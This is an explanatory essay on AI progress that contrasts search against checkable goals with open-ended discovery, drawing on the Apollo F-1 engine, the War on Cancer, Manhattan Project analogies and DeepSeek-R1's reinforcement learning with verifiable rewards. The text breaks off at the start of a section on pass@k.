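# Brute force on checkable goals versus open-ended discovery: two models of AI progress

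## What the two models of progress claim

Artificial intelligence has advanced fastest on tasks where the goal was set in advance and solutions could be checked against it. Programs learned to win at Go, to write code that passes its tests and, in 2026, to prove mathematical statements that had been open for decades. People sometimes compare this kind of progress to a large engineering project, usually the moon landing. In much of science, by contrast, someone first has to notice that a question is worth asking, and there is often no agreed way at the time to tell whether they are right.

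Sudoku shows the difference on a small scale. Solving a puzzle means filling in a grid under someone else's rules, and anyone can check the finished grid in seconds. It is harder to check whether someone has composed a puzzle that people will enjoy. A computer can confirm that the new grid has exactly one solution, but a puzzle with one solution may still not be enjoyable. Inventing Sudoku, when nobody was asking for it, is even harder to judge.

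A goal is checkable if something, called the checker, can reliably judge a proposed solution right or wrong, or score it, with far less effort than it takes to find one. The checker might be a test suite, a program that verifies proofs, an experiment or a panel of people. An assigned goal is one that people give to a system, rather than one the system proposes. Brute force means making progress through many attempts and a lot of computation, with a checker to pick out the successes. In a narrower sense, it means trying candidates with no guidance.

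### Three claims that often run together

The historical claim is that past AI progress came from sustained effort against checkable goals. Even critics of the approach accept something close to this. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) focuses mainly on what current systems lack, but it agrees that AI-assisted discovery has moved fastest where checking is automatic and takes little effort, as in code, mathematics and algorithm design.

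The reach claim is a forecast that the same method will keep working wherever a checker exists. The history doesn't establish this, because people chose which goals to attack partly by how tractable they looked, so a list of successes may make the method look better than it is. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, pointed out that the OpenAI system behind a celebrated batch of proofs that October had solved under 10% of the problems it received. Mathematical proofs are about as checkable as any goal, so a checker alone was not enough for the system to solve most of those problems.

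The transfer claim concerns whether success of this kind carries over to proposing goals. People disagree about this, and either view is compatible with the other two claims. Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, suggested in *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that the answer depends on how a hard problem is solved. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. If the proof connected two existing fields, it would require enormous breadth of knowledge, which might not help much with other work. If it required a new body of theory, Sanderson would be surprised if the ability stayed within mathematics. On this view, the difficulty of a solved problem is weak evidence about transfer, and the method of solution matters more.

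### Why checking can cost less than finding

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of searching Facebook's complete friendship records for 300 users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group in almost no time by looking up 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group is much harder, because a billion users form more than 10^2,000 different groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

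Checking a solution is easier than finding one because the checker examines one candidate, while the searcher faces the whole space of candidates, which multiplies with every part added to the solution. Cook (2024) gives the example of differential equations in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Textbook techniques for solving them can look like unexplained guesswork, but this does little harm, since anyone can put the guessed solution back into the equation and see whether it holds.

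Computer scientists ask a general version of the question, known as P versus NP: if a computer can quickly check solutions to a problem, can it also quickly find them? Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe the answer is no, though nobody has proved it.

Many tasks have no such gap. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Other proposals take much longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it does a population any good would take years. Wei also observes that people can widen the gap by working in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough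 set of test cases lets a reader check code without tracing through it. The reach claim applies "wherever a checker exists", and people can extend that range with effort.

### What makes a task easy to train on

Wei's 2025 essay proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. The essay breaks checkability into five properties.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
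2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the checker at once.
4. Low noise: the checker's verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

The list reflects how neural networks learn. Training makes a very large number of small adjustments to the network, and each needs a signal about which direction is better. Fast parallel checking supplies many signals, and low noise and fine grading make each one more informative. Andrej Karpathy, in a 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, describes the same idea as whether an AI can "practice". To practice, the system must be able to start afresh, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each.

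Wei supports the law by noting that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, since it is hard for a test without them to become popular. The benchmark record therefore contains few uncheckable tasks for comparison, and it can't show how much of the success is due to checkability. The law is also hard to refute, because Wei predicts only that AI will solve every *solvable* problem with all five properties within the next few years, and nobody may know in advance whether an open problem is solvable. Still, the mechanism seems sound, and the prediction would be in doubt if other methods solved many such problems while AI kept failing on them.

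### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1 in 10,000, a thousand attempts give only about a 10% chance of a success. Ten thousand give 63%, and 30,000 give about 95%. A system that is nearly always wrong can therefore be almost certain to produce at least one right answer if its operators can run enough attempts.

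Such rare successes do occur. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes an experiment that sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of school and competition mathematics problems. On many of the problems, only a small fraction of the answers were correct.

Repeated attempts are practical only if p is high enough. For the Facebook problem, blind guessing could have a p so small that no budget would ever help. A system that reaches 1 in 10,000 on a problem of that size has already made almost all of the progress toward a solution before the repetition starts. "Brute force" is a fair description of the repeated attempts, but not of whatever raised p to that level.

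The formula is also too optimistic when applied to a set of problems using their average success rate. Suppose the system has a 2 in 10,000 chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but 30,000 attempts now solve about 50% of the problems instead of 95%, and further attempts add almost nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for a given average, any spread in success rates lowers the share of problems solved. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) instead gives each problem its own success rate. Under mild assumptions about the hardest problems, each tenfold increase in attempts then removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining failures, which is much slower progress than the simple formula implies.

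All of this assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it accepts every right answer but also wrongly accepts 1% of the failures. Of 30,000 attempts at p = 1 in 10,000, about 3 are right and about 300 are wrong answers that get through. Only about 1% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts don't help, because they increase both numbers in proportion. If f is the rate of false acceptance, the share of accepted answers that are right is

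p / (p + f(1 − p)),

and N does not appear in it. For even half of the accepted answers to be right, f has to be as low as about 1 in 10,000. So the harder the problem, the better the checker needs to be. A search that stops at the first accepted answer does badly too: it would stop after about a hundred attempts on average, with a wrong answer 99 times in 100.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in programming. They took model-written code that had passed the ordinary tests for a standard set of exercises and ran it against a more thorough hidden set. Code from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For some of these models, no number of attempts would have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. When accepting wrong code carried a penalty, the best number of attempts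 was often below ten.

Formal proofs, which are written in a language that lets a computer check every step, largely escape this problem. Stroebl and colleagues assume that a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof. This is probably part of why mathematics has suited the method so well. Without a checker, a system has to choose among its own answers, for instance by taking the most common one. Bay and Yearick find that such a vote settles within a few dozen attempts, and on problems where the most common answer is wrong, extra attempts only make the vote more likely to choose it.

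### Defining open-ended discovery

Open-ended discovery is a process that keeps producing new and worthwhile problems, ideas or artefacts without a fixed end point. "New" and "worthwhile" are both slippery, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal definition that tries to pin them down. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, and an observer who has studied everything up to time t tries to predict the artefact that will appear at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the size of the observer's error. The system is open-ended for that observer when two conditions hold:

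- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is some T′ after T with a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However far ahead the observer looks, something less predictable is still to come.
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, the expected error falls with the longer history, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the past makes the next artefact easier to predict.

A television showing random static isn't novel, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels may be novel, but it isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help with the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, incomprehensible to a mouse, and already familiar to a much more intelligent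 alien.

The definition complicates any simple contrast between brute force and open-endedness, because a system with a fixed, checkable goal can count as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program, as open-ended because in training it kept producing strategies that surprised expert players and that those players could learn from, even though its goal was always to win at Go. They say that the foundation models of 2024, the large models behind chatbots, were not open-ended, since they learned from fixed datasets that an observer could in principle learn too. The premise that these models learn from fixed datasets has weakened now that developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on its own attempts by rewarding those that an automatic checker accepts.

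The definition lets the observer decide what is "worthwhile", because the observer's measure of error determines which features of an artefact count. This is reasonable for a formal definition, but it means a system can qualify without ever proposing a goal of its own, so a further distinction is necessary.

### Four levels of goal-proposing

Systems can propose goals at four levels, which shade into each other somewhat at the edges.

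1. Choosing the next step. People have set the problem, and the system picks a move within it, like a solver deciding which Sudoku cell to fill next.
2. Choosing a subproblem. The overall goal still comes from people, but the system decides on an intermediate target, such as a lemma to prove on the way to a theorem.
3. Posing a new problem. The system asks a question that nobody assigned. Composing a fresh Sudoku belongs here, and so does stating a conjecture, a mathematical statement that someone proposes as true before anyone has proved it.
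4. Making a new concept. The system introduces a definition, a quantity or a kind of object that lets people state problems they could not state before.

A checker for the assigned goal can still help when a system chooses steps or subproblems. A lemma can be credited once the theorem is proved, even if that happens much later. When the system poses a new problem, a checker may show that the question is well formed or hard, but not that the answer is worth caring about. Sanderson doubts that a good conjecture could ever be a convincing benchmark result, because the claim would depend on people agreeing that the conjecture was good. Patel adds that a benchmark and a training environment are basically the same thing, so what is hard to benchmark is also hard to train for.

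Concepts are harder still, and in their interview they discuss group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, at length. In the eighteenth century Lagrange began to study equations by asking how expressions behave when their variables are swapped. This did not solve the problem he was working on. Some fifty years later Galois took the idea much further, but the mathematical authorities of the day rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. By Sanderson's account, the idea took about a hundred years to settle into something mathematicians agreed was valuable, so a training process that relied on their agreement for feedback would get few attempts.

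Cao and Yang call this difficulty the "verifier gap" and distinguish it from slowness. A drug trial takes years, but everyone knows beforehand what success would look like, whereas the worth of a new concept may depend on problems that nobody can yet express. They propose a two-part test for whether a concept is worthwhile. It must save more in total across a family of tasks than it takes to describe, and it must make possible some tasks that were out of reach before. A new software function that takes 50 lines to write and saves 10 lines in each of 20 programs easily passes the first part, but someone has to supply the 20 programs to apply the test.

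Cao and Yang also rank systems on their own scale, from L0 to L3, by how much of the framework a system can change. L0 systems answer directly, and L1 systems improve their answers in a loop against a fixed checker. Both mostly involve choosing steps and subproblems. L2 systems can build reusable abstractions or search over research ideas, but people still supply the domain and the standard of success. So a system can pose problems, or even create small concepts, while still relying on an external checker. An L3 system would invent concepts across domains and revise its own standards for judging them. They find no current system that clearly does so.

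It is much less clear whether that is a lasting barrier. Before arguing that the value of group theory took a century to verify, Patel warned that people often give a deep reason why AI can't do something shortly before AI does it. Sanderson expects the first sign of any change to be mathematicians saying that a conversation with a model helped them decide what their field of research should be.

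## The Apollo programme and the War on Cancer

In May 1961, President Kennedy set the Apollo programme the goal of landing a man on the moon and bringing him home before 1970. The United States then had 15 minutes of crewed spaceflight experience, according to GPS Daily's *Solving combustion instability and saving America's first trips to the Moon*. Ten years later, President Nixon launched a campaign against cancer and explicitly invoked Apollo. The cancer campaign also had money and a stated aim, but it went very differently.

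### Apollo's budget and its parts

Kennedy asked in April 1961 for a space programme with dramatic results "in which we could win". According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA could answer quickly because it had been considering a crewed moon landing since 1959. So Kennedy picked the moon partly because engineers already thought they could get there. A list of AI successes has the same selection problem, since researchers also tend to choose goals they think they can reach.

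The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts the peak at roughly $42 billion a year, adjusted for inflation. NASA as a whole took about 4.4% of the federal budget at that time, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff rose from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966.

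All these people could work at once because the goal could be divided into parts, most of which engineers could test separately. For example, nobody knew whether the lunar surface would bear a lander's weight, and some scientists worried that astronauts would sink into it. NASA launched 21 robotic missions in seven years to photograph the moon, map it and practise landing. The crewed flights then added one or two new steps at a time. Apollo 7 tested the main spacecraft in Earth orbit, Apollo 8 flew it around the moon, Apollo 9 tested the lander near Earth, and Apollo 10 rehearsed nearly everything except the landing itself.

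### Combustion instability in the F-1 engine

The F-1 engine nearly delayed the rest of the Apollo programme. Five F-1s powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the moon rocket. Each burned three tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second to produce 1.5 million pounds of thrust. The engineers deliberately kept the design conservative. According to NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023), an executive at Rocketdyne, which built the engine, called it "a big dumb engine". Its injector, a plate about a metre across, sprayed fuel and oxygen into the combustion chamber through some 6,300 holes.

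The trouble was combustion instability, in which a small disturbance in the burning could grow into a pressure wave that circled the chamber about 500 times a second and wrecked the engine. Such waves started by themselves in 20 of the first 44 full-scale injector tests, with swings larger than the average pressure in the chamber. Engineers tried scaling up the injector of a smaller engine, but that failed. Early in 1961 Donald Hornig, one of the president's science advisers, reportedly suggested that the F-1 might be too big to work. Newer designs looked better until 28 June 1962, when instability destroyed an entire engine. Two more losses followed, and in January 1963 a senior NASA manager asked whether it was time to start on a backup.

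Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket's development, admitted in a memo that ten years of research had not produced an adequate understanding of the process. With no theory to design from, the industry had fallen back on "almost a completely empirical approach".

Rocketdyne's version of that approach was Project First, which ran from October 1962 to September 1966. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) counts about 2,000 full-scale tests in the project, out of some 3,200 in the F-1's development. The engineers tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 layouts of baffles, the metal ridges that divide the injector's face into compartments.

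Simply firing the engine was a poor test of stability, because instability occurred unpredictably. A design that became unstable in 1 firing out of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 firings without instability. Yet with five engines on every rocket, at least one would become unstable on about one launch in twenty. Checking a single design this way would take hundreds of firings, and engineers would have to start again after each modification.

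So the engineers caused the disturbance themselves. Within a second of the engine reaching full power, they set off a bomb in the chamber containing 13.5 grains of powder, less than a gram. The jolt was about as large as the chamber's normal pressure, and instruments timed how long the burning took to settle. Late in 1964 Rocketdyne was working to a limit of 100 milliseconds, which was reduced to 45 for the final design.

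The bomb let engineers produce a rare failure on demand. They could then score each design by its recovery time instead of only passing or failing it, as before, so they could tell whether a change had helped even when the engine was still far from good enough. This score is close to the continuous reward on Wei's list of what makes a task easy to train on. The first designs did not recover at all. Larger fuel holes slowed the fuel and moved the burning away from the injector. One design with larger holes recovered in 420 milliseconds on average, and enlarging the holes again cut that to 200 milliseconds. In a related design, slower fuel jets that met at a shallower angle brought the average down to 27 milliseconds. Oefelein and Yang give the most credit to tilting the oxygen jets next to the baffles away from the baffles, which cut typical recovery times from about 60 milliseconds to under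 13.

Project First was brute force in the broad sense, but the engineers were selective about what they tested. More than 90% of the tests went to one family of designs, and theoretical work at Princeton and elsewhere helped them decide what to change. They also succeeded without fully understanding why. They never fully eliminated a milder oscillation they called "buzz", and in 1967 a Rocketdyne executive said that the causes of instability were still not completely understood. The bomb test still seems to have measured the right thing, since none of the 65 F-1 engines flown on the Saturn V failed.

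Von Braun also complained that, with this approach, a fix for one engine usually didn't carry over to another. This is a small instance of the transfer problem. NASA got an excellent engine from thousands of checked attempts, but much less of a general method for designing engines. The attempts did produce useful test data, and three decades later Oefelein and Yang still regarded data from full-scale tests as the most reliable guide available to designers.

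### The War on Cancer

In December 1969 campaigners ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Nixon he could cure cancer and suggesting the country's 200th birthday, in 1976, as the date. In his State of the Union address of January 1971, Nixon called for the same kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken man to the moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December.

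The act authorised about $1.6 billion over three years. This was a large sum for medical research, but Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* lists $2.97 billion for Apollo in 1966 alone. The two projects therefore differed in funding as well as knowledge, and comparing them cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Still, the National Cancer Institute has spent well over $100 billion since then, so a shortage of funds is unlikely to be the main explanation.

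A bigger problem was that in 1971 nobody knew what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort at that stage to trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Cancer researchers also had nothing like Rocketdyne's test stand. A bomb test produced a result in a fraction of a second, whereas a trial of a cancer treatment can take years because the result that matters is how long patients live. Cancer is a large family of diseases, so curing one of them may do little for the others.

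Nobody had conquered cancer by 1976. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991, twenty years after the act. By the early 2020s it had fallen by about a third from that peak. Much of the fall came from people smoking less, and most of the rest from earlier detection and better treatment. Doctors learned to cure most cases of a few cancers, including childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer.

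The planners had not aimed for some of the most valuable results. The institute spent heavily on a search for viruses that cause human cancers, and viruses turned out to cause only a minority of them. But in 1976 the laboratory of Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, which was studying a virus that gives chickens tumours, helped show that the virus's cancer gene had come from a normal chicken gene. This led researchers to look for damage in patients' own genes, and eventually to drugs that target it, such as imatinib, which American regulators approved for a type of leukaemia in 2001. Work on the same class of viruses also gave scientists the tools they used to identify HIV in the 1980s.

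### Objectives and stepping stones

The AI researchers Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley offer a general theory of such outcomes in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which the blogger kingcnut summarises in *Review Essay*. The book begins with a robot in a maze. The robot can see the exit and always moves towards it. If a wall is in the way, the robot runs into it and stays there, because the route out first leads away from the exit.

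Lehman and Stanley argue that ambitious objectives are nearly always deceptive in this way. If people could see the route to a goal and follow it easily, the goal wouldn't be ambitious. The route runs through stepping stones, which are intermediate results that make later ones reachable but often look nothing like the goal. Engineers first used vacuum tubes to detect radio signals. ENIAC, an early computer, needed about 18,000 of them, but someone who set out to build a computer in 1900 would have had no obvious reason to work on radio receivers. Lehman and Stanley therefore recommend exploring whatever seems new and interesting, and letting the stepping stones accumulate.

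They accept that modest objectives work all the time. kingcnut counts even the moon landing among these, because by the 1960s many of the remaining steps were engineering problems that people could list and divide up. That was not yet true in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing travellers at the moon from a giant gun.

The history of the F-1 supports this reading, because the stepping stone existed before the objective. Rocketdyne had worked on large engines for the Air Force before NASA gave it the F-1 contract, and in April 1961, a month before Kennedy's speech to Congress, a prototype F-1 thrust chamber briefly produced 1.64 million pounds of thrust. The cancer campaign fits the theory in a different way, since its virus programme missed its target but led to something more useful.

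But the theory risks being circular. If a project succeeds, people can always say that its stepping stones were in place, and if it fails, that they weren't. The examples also come from a biased sample. People remember the chemist who discovered a sweetener by licking a finger but forget the much larger number of curious detours that led nowhere. The theory can help people choose projects only if they can tell beforehand which kind of objective each project has.

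### Telling the projects apart beforehand

Experts have a mixed record of judging whether such projects can succeed. Spiegelman was right about cancer, while Hornig's reported doubts about the F-1 proved wrong. *The Science of Moonshots*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes two more projects that scientists criticized at the start because the necessary technology didn't exist. The Human Brain Project aimed to simulate an entire human brain on a computer, and it ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without doing so. The Human Genome Project aimed to read all of human DNA when existing methods were much too slow, and it succeeded because its leaders made better sequencing technology their first goal. The critics were right in both cases that the technology was missing, but they could tell little from that about whether anyone could develop it.

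The genome project is also a counterexample to the strong version of Lehman and Stanley's argument. An important stepping stone was missing, and people built it deliberately, to reach a distant objective. It probably helped that they could measure progress on it directly, by how fast and cheaply a machine read DNA and in what lengths. It is much less obvious how to measure whether a partial brain simulation is on the right track.

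Levin and Maas propose a more systematic test in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. They say a problem has a large "surface area" when researchers can divide it into well-defined subproblems and work on them in parallel. Such a problem, they say, is on the "runway", where a crash programme could finish it within a few years. The atomic bomb had reached this stage by 1942, with separate problems in enrichment, metallurgy and explosives. Ten years earlier, the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend it on.

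This test gives the right answers for Apollo in 1961 and cancer in 1971, and people could have applied it at the time. The F-1 engine suggests also asking how quickly people can find out whether a change to each part has helped. Nobody in 1961 knew how to make that engine stable, so "stepping stones in place" can't mean that every problem has a known solution. The engineers had a specific problem and could try something new every few days, which was enough.

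Even so, people can wrongly believe they are on the runway. From 1983 to 1993, the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, in pursuit of something like human-level AI. Levin and Maas think the agency made this mistake. In 2020, they took the modest budgets of AI laboratories as evidence that nobody had reached the runway yet. Those budgets have since grown enormously. By their reasoning, this is evidence that investors now believe in a runway, but investors could be mistaken, as Levin and Maas think DARPA was.

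### Nelson's question

After 1969 people began to ask why a country that could reach the moon could not fix the poor districts of its own cities. Many blamed a lack of political will. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson agreed that politics was part of the problem, since a moon landing threatened few people's interests, whereas changes to schools or housing create losers who resist them. But he thought will and money would often not have been enough, because nobody knew how to do what people were asking for.

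In later work Nelson asked why know-how grows so unevenly, and compared medicine with schooling. A vaccine works much the same way in every town, and researchers can test it under controlled conditions. A teaching method that succeeds in one classroom may fail in the next, and it can be hard to tell which part of it mattered. Von Braun had the same difficulty with fixes that worked on only one engine, but he could test a fix by firing the next engine.

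Nelson's cases combine two obstacles, the lack of a technique for reaching a goal and disagreement about what the goal is. A large search with a good checker can help find the missing technique, but it can't do much about the disagreement, because someone has to settle what counts as success before anyone can build the checker.

### Manhattan, Apollo and AI

American officials tend to compare AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, more often than with Apollo. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended such a programme to acquire advanced AI, and an energy secretary who spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". President Trump also made the comparison in his order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* criticises choosing a weapons programme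 as the model when Apollo and the Human Genome Project were available.

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, argues mainly that the bomb was an unusually good candidate for a crash programme. Physicists had already done the hard science over about half a century. The remaining problems were difficult but well defined, such as separating one kind of uranium from another. Experts had gathered in one country, money was nearly unlimited, and fear of a German bomb kept everyone at work. The National Interest (2025) likewise traces the bomb to decades of open, publicly funded science rather than three years of wartime effort. Martin and Halina see no comparable understanding of intelligence, so they regard a crash programme in AI as a much riskier investment.

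When Martin and Halina wrote in 2019, no AI project came near the bomb's cost of about $30 billion in today's money, but several companies now each spend more than that on AI in a single year. The F-1 also suggests that the lack of a theory matters less than they think, at least where tests are quick. AI developers often can't explain why a change to training helps, but they can measure whether it does. Like NASA, they test in stages, usually on small models before large ones, and each attempt costs far less than a rocket firing. *Large Language Monkeys* generated five times as many answers to each mathematics problem as the number of tests Project First ran in four years.

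Martin and Halina's point about knowing when a project is finished has held up better. Everyone who worked on the bomb knew after the first test explosion that they had succeeded. Likewise, after six Apollo landings, NASA stated in its budget proposal in 1973 that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and asked for no further money. Researchers don't agree on what would count as achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at every kind of thinking. Martin and Halina acknowledge that systems for one task usually do have a clear criterion for success. So the analogy with Apollo works quite well for a single AI project, such as beating the best Go players or proving a given theorem, but poorly for AI as a whole.

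Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a national programme modelled on Apollo. They prefer Apollo mostly because of how it was run, since it was public and civilian, while the Manhattan Project was secret and had a single use. But they want AGI that is trustworthy, reflects American values and broadly benefits Americans, and people disagree about what would meet those aims, much as they do about Nelson's schools. Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal while people argued about its form and who should control it.

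Historical comparisons can still be useful for other purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history and finds that such precedents can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. In those works, researchers mostly look for lessons about security, international agreements and safety regulation, and these lessons may hold whether or not a crash programme could build AGI.

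## DeepSeek-R1: training a language model against a checker

The F-1 engineers used their bomb test to choose between their own designs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses a checker to pick out good attempts, but then uses the results to train the model that made them. Each success therefore tends to raise the model's chance of succeeding on later attempts, whereas in a plain search that chance stays the same however many attempts the operators make. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to the method in January 2025 with its R1 model.

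### AlphaZero and self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, was an important precursor. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and the rules of each game. The rules served as the checker because they determine who has won. Training adjusted AlphaZero's neural network to predict the winner more accurately and to favour the moves its look-ahead search had preferred.

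Self-play always gave AlphaZero an opponent about as strong as itself, so it always had a chance of winning. But a language model working through a fixed list of mathematics problems may find some of them far too hard to solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out another difference. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a language model may write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one answer, choosing each from a vocabulary of many thousands. If it started from random output, it would practically never write a correct solution for the checker to reward. RLVR therefore starts from a base model, which has already learned from a very large body of text to write plausible answers.

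### One step of training

DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Each training step used 32 questions and had four parts.

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. In each it reasoned first and then gave a final answer in a marked place.
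2. A program checked the final answers. In mathematics it compared them with the known result, and in programming it ran the code on test cases.
3. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
4. It adjusted the network to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts this with much more subjective rewards based on which text people prefer to read. R1-Zero also earned a reward for following the required layout, but the example below leaves that reward out.

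The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns the rewards into an "advantage" for each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for the other six. It limits how much one step can change these probabilities, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent version of itself.

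If a share p of the group is correct, each correct answer gets +√((1 − p)/p), so rare successes have a particularly strong effect. A correct answer gets +2.65 if it is the only one among eight, but +0.38 if seven of the eight are correct.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all eight are correct, but then the model has little left to learn. Programmers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero in these cases.

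### Goals within occasional reach

RLVR therefore works only on goals that the model already reaches occasionally. With 16 answers per question, a model that succeeds 10% of the time will produce at least one success in 81% of groups. At a 1% success rate this falls to 15%, and at 1 in 10,000 to about 0.16%. R1-Zero went through its question set only 1.6 times, so a question that hard would probably never have contributed anything to training.

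The problems a model can solve may change during training, because improving on easier questions may lead it to solve harder ones occasionally. Easier questions are not always enough, however. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested models that could reliably carry out every component skill of a task but never produced a complete solution in training. Reinforcement learning could fail to improve these models. A modest amount of direct teaching on how to combine the skills made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

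Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what each model could solve. They picked 20 problems near that limit, half of which the model had not solved at all. The model was trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to these problems, and then trained with ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. GRPO without the stronger model's solutions lowered that share by 0.5 points.

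### R1's results and influence

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and generated about 5.3 million answers. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model gave the most common of several answers, it scored 86.7%. Both final scores were well above the average human competitor's.

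R1-Zero's answers became much longer during training. It increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that emerged without being taught. But Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found similar reflective behaviour in base models, so training may have made this behaviour more common rather than created it.

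R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added other kinds of training for the released model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's original report, describes four stages: training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, reinforcement learning, training on more examples that included tasks such as writing, and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely more than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chatbot answers, it scored 87.6%, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero. Training against exact checkers had given R1-Zero nearly all of R1's mathematical ability but left it a poor general assistant.

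R1 also improved little on large software projects. Guo and colleagues explain that they had used little reinforcement learning on such projects because the tests take a long time to run. This fits Wei's claim that the speed of checking affects how easily a model can learn a task.

Later models have surpassed these scores, but the method has lasted. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who called R1 "quite influential" on reinforcement learning research in 2025. In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* described RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models after their initial training on text, and GRPO as its default algorithm.

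### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it became more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only makes a model more consistent, the base model should catch up when both get enough attempts.

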